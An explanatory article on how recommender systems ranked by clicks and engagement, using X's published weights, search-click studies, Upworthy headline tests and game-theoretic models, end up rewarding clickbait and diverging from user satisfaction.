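# Clicks as a proxy for user satisfaction, and how optimising for engagement leads to clickbait, compulsive use and preference change

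## How recommender systems came to be trained on clicks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, articles or products, for each person who uses a service. Facebook's News Feed, TikTok's For You page and Google Discover all use recommender systems. These services hold far more material than anyone could look through, so the order of items largely determines what people see. Most recommenders learn that order from engagement, which is users' recorded behaviour, including clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Engineers train a model to predict how each person will engage with an item, and the service puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top. This is usually called engagement-based ranking.

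Engagement is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for user utility, which is harder to measure. User utility is how much an item or a session is worth to the user, by the user's own considered judgement. Surveys capture part of it by asking people, after they have read or watched something, whether it was worth it, and that judgement is called satisfaction. Clicks and satisfaction often agree, since people mostly open things they like, but they also differ in everyday situations. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or watch a video out of temptation, without valuing either.

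### From a request to a feed

The social network X publishes the code behind its For You feed, which makes it the easiest large recommender to follow. When someone opens the app, one component fetches recent posts from accounts they follow. Another searches the rest of the network. It turns the person's history into a list of numbers, turns every post into a list of the same length, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. *Explaining consumer feed* (Rijo, 2026) reports that X's code caps these candidates at 1,000 from one retrieval system and 1,200 from another, then runs 17 filters to remove posts such as duplicates, old posts and those by blocked authors. Other companies also build their feeds in two stages, first searching for candidates with little compute, then ranking the few that remain more carefully.

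The ranking stage begins with prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, reads the person's past engagement and estimates the probability of each action that person might take on each candidate post. The documentation that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen such actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. By August the number had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. The system then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

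$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_k w_k \cdot P(\text{action}_k \mid u, i)$$

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the post, and *w* is the weight X's engineers gave action *k*. The weight is positive for actions that X treats as approval and negative for signs of annoyance.

The example in the table shows how much depends on the weights. It uses six of the weights that X published in August 2026 (shown in brackets) and invented probabilities for one user and three posts, all from accounts the user follows.

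| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Click (0.4) | "Not interested" (−43.2) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.197 |
| Angry political claim | 5% | 8% | 0.4% | 15% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.345 |
| Long explainer | 8% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.187 |

The political claim ranks first by a wide margin because of replies, which contribute 0.40 of its score. With the same predictions from the model, ranking by likes alone would put the photo first and the political claim last, while ranking by clicks alone would put the photo last. X's code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the author and the viewer follow each other. If that applied only to the photo, its score would rise to 0.497 and it would rank first.

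After summing the scores, the system adjusts them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score, a third to 43.75%, and posts from strangers to 75%. It then selects the top 50 posts, runs safety checks, and shows 35. These steps either treat each post individually or compare posts for similarity. The model scores each candidate separately, and the formula doesn't estimate whether the half-hour as a whole will be worth the user's time.

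As the person scrolls, the service logs what they do. Each post on the screen becomes a training example, with a one for every action the person took and a zero for every action they didn't. Engineers retrain the model on these records so that its probabilities match what people did, and the new model selects the next posts. This creates a feedback loop, because the recommendations shape the behaviour that later models are trained on. The records also cover only posts that an earlier version of the system showed. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the ranking, so apart from the safety filters and the adjustments, the model can learn what is relevant to people only from past engagement.

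### What companies disclose about their weights

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list. Besides the six in the table, it includes weights of 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, and 5 for quoting a post or sending it by direct message. Opening a photo or video has a weight of 0.05, and each predicted second spent looking at a post has a weight of 0.004. A block has a weight of −31.2 and a mute −58.8.

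Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, and the number of past likes or reports is not part of the sum. Social Media Today presented the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to explain that the weights apply to probabilities. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to affect the score. On those figures, the average post loses less than half as much from the report term as it gains from the like term.

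The company also changes the weights. Twitter, as X was then called, released an earlier formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had updated the file once since the release. X has changed the new formula too. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by a user called Mick in early December 2026, reported that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, the weight on a click had fallen to 0.274, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps since August.

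Outsiders know much less about other platforms' systems. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called X the only major social network to open any of its recommendation code. It reported that researchers found even X's January release, which preceded the August weights, of little use for understanding the platform. Meta's *Ranking and content* says Facebook's feed uses thousands of signals and lists them by category, but deliberately gives less detail on those that identify problematic content. Most of what the public knows about Facebook's past scoring comes from leaks. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which summarises the Washington Post's analysis of internal documents, describes a system with more than 10,000 variables in which an average post scored a few hundred points and a few posts reached a billion. Even X's published files do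 not show how the company selects and prices advertisements.

### Why clicks replaced star ratings

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. GroupLens, a 1990s research project, had readers of online newsgroups score articles from one to five and used the scores to predict what similar readers would like. Netflix made the approach famous in 2006 when it offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. A star rating is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want or like when asked.

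Ratings have practical drawbacks. Most people rarely leave them, and those who do are not typical users. Scores also tend to cluster. YouTube reported in 2009 that the great majority of its ratings were five stars, and it soon replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down. There are also no ratings from new users or for new items.

Clicks are easier to collect than ratings. Every visitor produces them, including visitors who would never fill in a form. They cost the company nothing to collect, don't interrupt anyone, and arrive within seconds of the recommendation. The service can also treat an item that someone scrolled past as a refusal. For a neural network that needs billions of examples, and for a feed of posts that may be stale within a day, it is hard to see how ratings could have competed. Platforms later added viewing time and surveys, but most of the data still came from behaviour.

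The way companies test their software also favoured clicks. In an A/B test, a company splits users at random into two groups, changes the ranking for one group, and compares the results. Because the split is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the change. The company needs a number to compare, and detecting a small improvement takes a lot of data. If a change raises the click-through rate, the share of times an item is shown that end in a click, from 5% to 5.05%, the company needs about three million showings per group to detect it, by the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes and treating every showing as independent. A large platform can collect that many in minutes. If the company instead measures the share of surveyed users who call an item worth their time, and a change raises it by the same proportion, from 70% to 70.7%, it needs about 69,000 answers per group. If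 one showing in ten thousand produces an answer, collecting them takes nearly 700 million showings per group.

A team that tests dozens of ideas a month can quickly find out which ones increase clicks, but it learns slowly, or never, which ones improve satisfaction. The length of the test also matters. If a change makes people click more this week but tire of the service over the following year, a two-week test records only the increase in clicks.

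Advertising made it profitable to train on clicks. Facebook introduced News Feed in September 2006 and began placing sponsored stories in it in January 2012. Instagram announced in March 2016 that it would order posts by likely interest instead of showing the newest first. Rijo describes a feed as a sequence of slots into which a company can place advertisements, and X's code leaves at least three ordinary posts between one advertisement and the next. A user who scrolls through 60 posts can therefore see up to 20 advertisements, while one who stops at 45 can see up to 15. Most platforms do not disclose what share of positions they sell, so outsiders cannot work out how much an extra minute of scrolling earns. Still, a change that keeps people scrolling tends to raise both engagement and revenue in the same test, so a company has little commercial reason to doubt engagement as a metric.

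### The assumption behind the choice

Companies wanted to use clicks for reasons of convenience and money, but the justification for using them comes from the economic idea of revealed preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to study consumers without guessing at their states of mind. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and took the first, the economist records that the shopper prefers the first. Applied to a feed, the argument is that people know their own interests and click on what interests them, so a system that raises clicks is giving them more of what they want. X relies on this reasoning when its documentation describes the model as using what a person liked, replied to and shared to determine "what content is relevant to you".

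There are good reasons to train recommender systems on clicks. People misreport their tastes when asked, often in ways that flatter them, so a streaming service that relied on its customers' stated fondness for documentaries might serve them badly. Using behaviour as the guide also respects users in a way that deferring to an editor's opinion of what is good for them does not. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) argues for other targets but grants that clicks and likes carry useful information about what matters to people.

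How well a choice shows what a person values depends on the conditions under which they made it. Samuelson's shopper gave up money, could see both baskets, and had time to compare them, so the purchase is decent evidence of what the shopper values. Someone scrolling a feed gives up only a second or two, sees a headline instead of the article, and picks from a handful of options that the system has already chosen. Their click is weaker evidence, and weaker still if people act on impulses that they would disown on reflection. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study which found that X's ranking treats outrage as interest and fills feeds accordingly.

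### What happens when a system selects hard on a proxy

Clicks are weak evidence of satisfaction, but when selection is mild, a correlated measure is still better than none. Recommenders, however, select very strongly, and a simple model shows why this matters.

Let an item's appeal to clickers be *C* = *U* + *E*, where *U* is its utility to the user and *E* is everything else that draws a click, such as a misleading title or a shocking picture. If *U* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of an item's above-average appeal comes from *E*. The most clickable of ten items has an expected utility about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.5 for the most useful item. With a million items, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. The user still gains from the larger pool, but the shortfall grows from about 0.45 to about 1.4 because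 selecting more strongly for *C* also selects more strongly for *E*.

Ranking by clicks works less well if *E* has a heavy tail instead of following a bell curve, so that a few items are extraordinarily good at getting clicks for reasons unrelated to their worth, while *U* has no such extremes. The items at the top of the ranking are then there almost entirely because of *E*, and as the pool grows their expected utility falls back towards that of an item picked at random. This can happen even when clicks and utility are well correlated across the whole catalogue, because the correlation mostly reflects the ordinary items in the middle, while a feed shows the items at the top. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control.

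A/B testing adds a second round of selection. The ranking formula picks the items with the highest predicted engagement, and the company then picks the formulas that produced the most engagement in tests. A formula that raises engagement by selecting items with higher *E* passes these tests as easily as one that selects items with higher *U*. The harm in practice depends on how large *E* is for real clicks and what it consists of.

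## What a click measures and what it leaves out

People click on an item before they see what is inside it. At that moment they have a title, perhaps a picture and a line of text, and the item's place on the screen. For a click to happen, the person has to notice the item and its visible part has to appeal to them. Researchers who study search engines write this as a product:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined} \mid \text{position}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{examined})$$

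The examination hypothesis explains a click by two factors, whether the person looked at the item and how attractive the item was. Neither factor refers to the article, video or product behind the link. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits Richardson and colleagues with the hypothesis and Craswell and colleagues with its formal statement.

### Position bias

Suppose 10% of people who look at headline X click on it, compared with 20% for headline Y. X is at the top of the page, where 80% of visitors look, and Y is further down, where 30% look. X then gets a click on 8% of visits and Y on only 6%, so a model that learns from raw clicks will keep X at the top, where it will continue to get more clicks. This effect is called position bias. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes the usual way to quantify it, which is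 to give one position, typically the first, a value of 1 and express the others relative to it. Y's position has a value of 0.375 (30 divided by 80). Dividing Y's 6% by 0.375 gives 16%, which is twice X's 8% and matches the difference in how often people click on each headline when they look at it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. In the 29 usable recordings, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. That might only mean that Google had put the better result first, so the researchers tested 22 more students, secretly swapping the top two results for some and reversing the whole list for others. Separate judges compared the results for relevance.

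When the top two results were swapped, the judges preferred the lower one on 36 pages. Students clicked only the upper result on 10 of those pages and only the lower one on 7. Where the judges preferred the upper result, students clicked only that one on 15 pages and only the lower one on 1. Relevance clearly mattered, but so did the students' trust in Google's ordering. This is a problem for the formula, because position seems to affect both whether people look at a result and how appealing they find it.

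Whether students clicked on a result also depended partly on the alternatives. Students who saw the reversed lists, with poor results at the top, clicked on results that the judges had ranked lower, at 3.27 on average compared with 2.67 for the other students.

These groups were small, but a much larger experiment also found that the simplest models fall short. In 2008 Craswell and colleagues altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several models of the clicks that followed. Models in which attention declines steadily down the page did not fit well. A "cascade" model, in which people read downwards, click the first result that looks worthwhile and stop there, fit best for results near the top. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) still multiplies a result's relevance by the effect of its position, but lets that effect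 vary from one query to the next.

Companies can correct for much of this by shuffling a small share of results to estimate how much position affects clicks, or by logging which posts reached a phone's screen. But even perfectly corrected clicks only measure how attractive an item looks to users.

### Two headlines

*Modeling Attractiveness and Multiple Clicks in Sponsored Search Results* (2014) separates attractiveness from post-click relevance, which concerns the page that the person finds after clicking. Adding a similar factor for satisfaction gives the probability that showing an item produces a satisfied reader:

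$$P(\text{satisfied reader}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{examined}) \times P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{click})$$

The extra factor can reverse a ranking. Suppose a service shows two headlines 1,000 times each, in equally good positions.

| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 60 |
| Share of clickers satisfied | 30% | 80% |
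| Satisfied readers | 30 | 48 |
| Disappointed readers | 70 | 12 |

Suppose articles A and B are each shown to 1,000 people. A gets 100 clicks and satisfies 30 of those readers, while B gets 60 clicks and satisfies 48. Ranking by click-through rate puts A first, at 10% to B's 6%, although B satisfies 60% more readers. A would have to satisfy 48% of its readers to match B, even if disappointing clicks did no harm. If each disappointing click cancels half of a satisfying one, A's total falls to −5 and B's to 42.

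The table also leaves out the 900 people who did not click on A and the 940 who did not click on B. Suppose B's headline is "Council votes to keep the library open", and one in ten of those 940 people wanted to know only that. The headline alone satisfied another 94 people, about twice as many as B satisfied through clicks, but the service recorded them all as refusals.

### Regretted clicks and satisfied non-clickers

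Tim Groot Kormelink and Irene Costera Meijer asked 56 Dutch news users to browse a site of their choice and say what was going through their minds. In *What clicks actually mean* they identify 30 distinct considerations for clicking or not clicking. The American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories* gives examples from the study. Some people clicked because a name in the headline sounded familiar but they could not quite place it. Others clicked because a story irritated them, such as one about an anti-gay law in Uganda. People also passed over stories on subjects they cared about, because the headline had already told them most of the story or because they had no time for a long read on the way to work. *Beyond Clicks* (Bruns 2014), reporting on a conference talk about the research, notes that people who are checking, scanning or snacking on news rarely click. The study cannot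 show how common each motive is, but it gives reason to doubt that a click signals approval of a story or that a missing click signals a lack of interest.

*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) gives a rough estimate of how often a results page could satisfy users without a click. It studied Google searches after which the user neither clicked on anything nor searched again for 24 hours. Search companies had generally counted these as failures, but someone who types "weather New York" and sees the forecast on the results page has no reason to click. The researchers sampled such queries from a week in autumn 2008, in three countries, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one.

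| Abandoned queries that a results page could answer | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds, since they include doubtful cases and rest on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted. The researchers then checked Google's actual results pages and judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the answerable mobile queries and 56% of those on PCs. Search engines now put far more answers on the results page, so the figures are out of date, but the change has probably made a missing click even less informative.

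*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) points out that many email newsletter subscribers read the headlines and never open an article, so their behaviour may not show whether they liked the selection.

### Asking people after they click

A laboratory study can ask people whether they were satisfied after every click and get an answer, but few users of a real service respond. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. The response rate is below 2%, even though answering takes one tap and doesn't interrupt playback.

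*Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how 32 people responded to high- and low-quality news stories. Three experts labelled stories from Sogou's Chinese news feed as high or low quality. Each participant browsed four lists of 15 stories, of which 30% were low quality. The researchers arranged the lists so that both kinds had the same spread of positions and topics. Whenever participants clicked on a story, they rated how much they expected to like it, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then rated it again after reading.

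Participants clicked on 36.3% of the low-quality stories and 31.4% of the high-quality ones. The gap was wider in one week of logs from the real feed, where the click-through rate was 15.4% for low-quality stories and 8.4% for the others. Outside assessors also rated the low-quality titles as more tempting, at 2.16 compared with 1.61 on a four-point scale. But on the topics that interested them most, participants expected to like the low-quality stories at 3.49 and rated them 2.99 after reading, while their ratings of high-quality stories fell only slightly, from 3.90 to 3.81.

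Part of that result follows from how the experts defined quality. They counted an exaggerated or misleading headline as one sign of low quality, so low-quality stories would tend to have tempting titles. The live figures also lack the laboratory's control over position. The fall in ratings after reading is stronger evidence, because the same people rated the same stories twice. The study also found an effect like the one in the reversed Google lists. People were more likely to click on a story if the one before it was poor (35% compared with 29%).

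### Hesitation and tolerance

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied responses between wanting an item and rejecting it in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. They use "hesitation" for uncertainty that takes extra effort to resolve before a person decides whether they are interested. It becomes "tolerance" when the person carries on with the item after realising that they don't want it. A service that counts clicks records both as interest.

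The researchers ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers, and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. The first asked whether people had ever hesitated over a recommendation. 94% said they had, but this doesn't show how often it happened. More usefully, 59% of those in the second survey said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time when they spent a long while on something and then found it uninteresting. The researchers also report that 54% of users who opened a product's details went no further. They interpret this as disinterest, though a shopper who opens a kettle's page and decides against buying it may still be satisfied with the click.

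On Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app, users with more signs of tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. The Taobao result is weak evidence because tolerance was measured by the number of clicks that led to nothing, and activity by the number of clicks. Anyone who clicked unusually often in the first week would score high on tolerance and would probably click less the following week anyway.

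Live experiments on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users are more informative. The platform's ranking model had treated every click as a success. The researchers changed the training data so that a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. The other clicks counted as failures in two tests and as weak successes in two more. Each test ran for seven days with 80,000 users in the experimental group. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67% and 0.36% in the first pair of tests, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the second. Total time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three of the four tests and hardly changed in the other.

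The daily results ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, which is too much variation for any single test to show a clear gain. But all four averages are positive, and the 28 days together make a real gain more likely than not. If the gain is real, some of the clicks and minutes that the old model was optimised for were worth little to users. The researchers did not ask these users whether they were more satisfied, and returning the next day is not a direct measure of satisfaction. Their label is also crude, because everyone watches some videos they enjoy for less than their own average time.

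### Subtracting the appeal of the headline

One way to correct the problem is to collect better feedback after the click, such as dwell time. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tries to correct it using clicks as the only feedback. It divides an item's features into exposure features, which people see before clicking, and content features, which they see afterwards. For a news article, the title and description are exposure features and the text is a content feature.

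An ordinary model trained on clicks learns to rely on exposure features, because those are what made people click. The proposed method estimates how attractive the item would be if the exposure features were all it had, and takes that amount off. It trains two predictors on the same clicks. One uses all the features and produces a score *Y*. The other uses only the exposure features, and its output, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, is *s*. The model's prediction for a click is *Y* × *s*. For an imaginary item with the same exposure but no other information, the method replaces *Y* with *c*, the user's average *Y* over all items. The final ranking uses the difference:

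$$\text{score} = Y \cdot s - c \cdot s = (Y - c)\, s$$

Suppose a user has *c* = 0.5. A misleading video has *Y* = 0.6 and a very attractive cover, *s* = 0.9, while a better video has *Y* = 0.8 and a plainer cover, *s* = 0.6. Without the subtraction, the score is *sY*, and the misleading video ranks higher, with 0.54 against 0.48. With it, the score is *s*(*Y* − *c*), and the misleading video ranks lower, with 0.09 against 0.18. The cover still affects the score because *s* remains in the formula. A more attractive cover raises the score of an item above the user's average and lowers the score of one below it.

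The experiments used 1.5 million clicks from TikTok and 1.4 million from Adressa, a Norwegian news dataset. To approximate satisfaction, testing was limited to clicks that ended in a "like". On TikTok that meant a thumbs-up, a favourite or watching to the end, and 39% of clicks qualified. On Adressa it meant staying for more than 30 seconds, and 69% qualified. Each model was scored with NDCG, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when liked items are nearer the top of the list, here one of ten items. The method raised the score from 0.0333 to 0.0370 on TikTok, a gain of 11.11%, and from 0.0817 to 0.0878 on Adressa, a gain of 7.47%.

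Simpler fixes mostly did worse than the new method. Removing exposure features usually hurt results, since titles also give accurate information about the content. Training only on the liked clicks cut the TikTok score by 11.71%, apparently because it threw away too much data. One fix nearly matched the new method on TikTok, scoring 0.0367. It took the ordinary model's top 20 items and moved up those with a high ratio of likes to clicks. This requires the feedback that Wang and colleagues wanted to do without, but a platform that already collects likes might reasonably start with this method.

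All of these tests used old records, and nobody saw the new rankings, so it is unknown whether people would have been happier with them. The researchers acknowledge that the liked clicks are a biased sample, because an item has to look attractive to get clicked. Counting a short video as liked because someone finished it is also a loose definition of liking.

The approach is also limited because people click before they see the content. Content features can predict clicks only indirectly, for instance because titles usually describe what follows or because people return to creators they know. The method therefore depends on most items being presented reasonably honestly. If nearly every headline oversold its article, clicks would contain little information about which articles were good, and subtraction could not recover that information.

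### Where clicks do track value

Clicks are much more reliable as comparisons than as endorsements. If someone clicks on the third search result after passing over the first two, they probably preferred it to both. Joachims and colleagues extracted such preferences from students' clicks and found that 80.8% agreed with those of human judges. Guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. The rule avoids much of the position bias because it only uses cases in which the person went against the ranking. It also worked when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. Joachims (2007) later found that such comparisons remain accurate across a chain of reworded searches.

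In the same study, the judges rated some search results twice, once from the short description on the results page and once from the full page. On average, preferences drawn from clicks agreed with the full-page ratings only about three percentage points less often than with the description ratings. Google builds its descriptions largely from the page's text, so they are a fair guide to what the reader will find.

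Clicks also track satisfaction fairly well for academic papers. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) found a correlation of 0.78 between users' ratings of recommendations and click-through rates. Titles of papers tend to be descriptive, and someone looking for literature usually knows what they need. The paper also argues that the two measures should stay close, because users who keep getting poor recommendations will eventually ignore them. That is plausible for a tool that people use for a specific purpose and can easily stop using, but less so for a feed where the people who write the headlines profit from each click.

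## How ranking by clicks rewards clickbait

Clickbait is a headline, thumbnail or opening that draws clicks by promising more than the content gives. The examples so far have treated the articles on offer as fixed, but over time ranking also changes what gets made, because writers and video makers notice which of their posts spread and make more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement-based ranking as a "selection environment" for messages and argues that research on whether feeds change their readers' opinions misses this effect on supply.

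### The withheld answer

Much clickbait works by telling readers there is something they don't know. The usual explanation comes from the economist George Loewenstein (1994), who described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. *The psychology of curiosity* also set out to explain why curiosity is intense and short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it tends to disappoint. This is a problem for a service that counts clicks, because the disappointment comes after the click and so isn't counted.

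How curious people are depends partly on the size of the gap in their knowledge. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) cites a trivia experiment in which people were most curious about an answer when they were roughly 50% confident that they already knew it. In two experiments in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people could read or skip the chapters of an article. Those who had answered a third of the questions on a chapter correctly were more likely to read it if the researchers showed them that score.

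To attract clicks, a headline writer has to show readers that there is something they don't know without telling them what it is. "Nobody expected what the council did to this library" would probably get more clicks than "Council votes to keep the library open" for the same article, because the second headline already gives the outcome.

### Headline tests at Upworthy

The best evidence on this comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters". *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising on visitors and usually published the winner. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, in which the site randomly assigned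 visitors to versions of a headline and image about 538 million times. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined.

Since the story stays the same within a test, any real difference in clicks comes from the packaging. For a story about a little girl's answer to a question about some cartoons, the headline "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had a click-through rate of 0.83%. The rate was 1.10% for a version that didn't mention the girl or the cartoons and said only that the writer had known which one she would pick and that it "Still Crushed Me". In another test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work had a rate of 0.92%, while one that appealed to their support for the troops had 0.21%. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and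 colleagues, 2023) shows a pair with rates of 12.3% and 5.5%.

The average effect of any single feature is much smaller than in these examples. Across 12,448 tests, Robertson and colleagues found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so a negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

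Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used the archive to work out why earlier experiments on withholding information disagreed. In three of nine published results, curiosity headlines reduced interest, in two they increased it, and in four they had no clear effect. Those experiments had mostly sorted headlines into two kinds, but Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored each headline for concreteness, using ratings of how easily people can picture each word ("tomato" scores 5, "idea" 1.62). They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests that held the image constant.

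When all the headlines in an Upworthy test were very vague, a more concrete one had a higher predicted click-through rate (0.91% compared with 0.86%), so a headline can withhold too much. When all were very concrete, a vaguer one did better (1.17% compared with 1.06%). Only 8.7% of the tests fell in the range where more concreteness significantly helped, while 50.9% fell in the range where it significantly hurt, so for Upworthy's editors, following the clicks usually meant choosing a less concrete headline.

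*The Language That Drives Engagement*, another analysis of the archive, found that wording affects clicks, but that earlier research and industry advice did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. A publisher that tests several headlines for every story can still keep the one that gets the most clicks, without a theory of curiosity to explain why.

The archive's tests included only people already on Upworthy's site, who may have had an unusual taste for its style. Random assignment also seems to have failed between June 2013 and January 2014, probably because a cache served one version at a time. According to the Upworthy Research Archive website, a check of six peer-reviewed studies with their authors found no earlier result materially affected. Robertson and colleagues found that later headlines drew fewer clicks than early ones, which they attribute to the style losing its novelty.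 A change in who visited the site could also have contributed.

### What writers do when clicks pay

Upworthy's tests show how readers respond to headlines, but not how writing changes when the writer's pay depends on clicks. Serra-Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*. She hired 149 freelance writers, who produced 595 summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, each with a headline and about three sentences. Every writer received a fee, typically $20, and could earn a $5 bonus. For one group the bonus depended on whether a reader could answer questions about the research, for another on whether a reader clicked to read more, and for a third on whether a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

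The writers paid for clicks put a smaller amount of accurate information into their summaries, but no more false information. They left out details of the researchers' methods and added material to make the work seem relevant to the reader. Like the group paid for sharing, they also used more than twice as many exclamation and question marks. Their summaries raised the click rate from 20% to 25%.

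Readers who clicked received the research materials and learned more. Among readers who saw only a summary, those shown one written for clicks or shares scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the questions than those shown an informative one. Overall, the additional clicks made up for most of this loss, though with a different share of clickers the net effect could be a gain or a loss. Readers of the clickbait summaries were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended what the research suggested, which was wrong in four cases out of five.

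Fact-checking would catch little of this, because the false impressions came from what the summaries left out. Misleading headlines may cause more lasting damage. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports experiments with 629 and 1,674 people, in which those who read a full article under an accurate headline understood it best. Correct information in the body of the article probably did not fully undo the effect of a clickbait headline.

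### A game between creators

Serra-Garcia's writers were not competing for places in a feed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when creators do compete and the platform ranks by engagement. Each creator makes one item and chooses two things about it: its quality *q*, and its level *g* of gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline or an offensive tone. In the simplest version everything is linear:

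$$\text{cost} = q + \gamma g \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g \qquad \text{utility} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha$$

Quality and gaming both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike gaming. γ is the effort needed for a unit of gaming relative to a unit of quality, and it is always below 1, since rewording a post takes less work than checking its facts. The user's tolerance for gaming is *t*, and α is the value to the user of an item made with no effort.

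All the creators choose what to make at the same time. A user then arrives, and the platform excludes any item that would give this user negative utility, because the user would refuse it. It shows the remaining item with the highest engagement. That item's creator receives a prize of 1, and every creator incurs the cost of what they made.

Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator can do better by changing only their own. The creators have to randomise, because a rival who knew exactly what someone would make could beat it by adding slightly more.

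### Why better articles carry more clickbait

The first result is that quality and gaming rise together. Gaming is always the way to increase engagement with the least effort, and its only limit is that too much makes the user leave. So creators add gaming until the user is about to leave. A creator who wants still more engagement then has to add quality to keep the user.

If *t* = 1 and α = 0.5, a creator can use 0.5 units of gaming with no quality, but needs 0.3 units of quality to use 0.8 of gaming and 0.6 to use 1.1. Every item a creator would sensibly make lies on this rising line, so the best-researched article also has the most sensational headline. Good work here makes more clickbait possible, although people often think of clickbait as a substitute for it.

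### When gaming costs more

The second result is that average quality falls as gaming becomes more expensive. No creator will spend more than 1 to win a prize of 1, so spending on gaming leaves less for quality. If gaming is free, a creator who spends the full amount can put all of it into quality, reaching *q* = 1 and *g* = 1.5. If γ = 0.5, the same creator spends half a unit on gaming and reaches only *q* = 0.5 and *g* = 1. A creator who cut back on gaming to save money would lose to one who didn't.

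The table applies the equilibrium formulas to two creators, again with *t* = 1 and α = 0.5. The averages are for the item the user sees.

| Ranking by | Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality | Gaming | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Chance | any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

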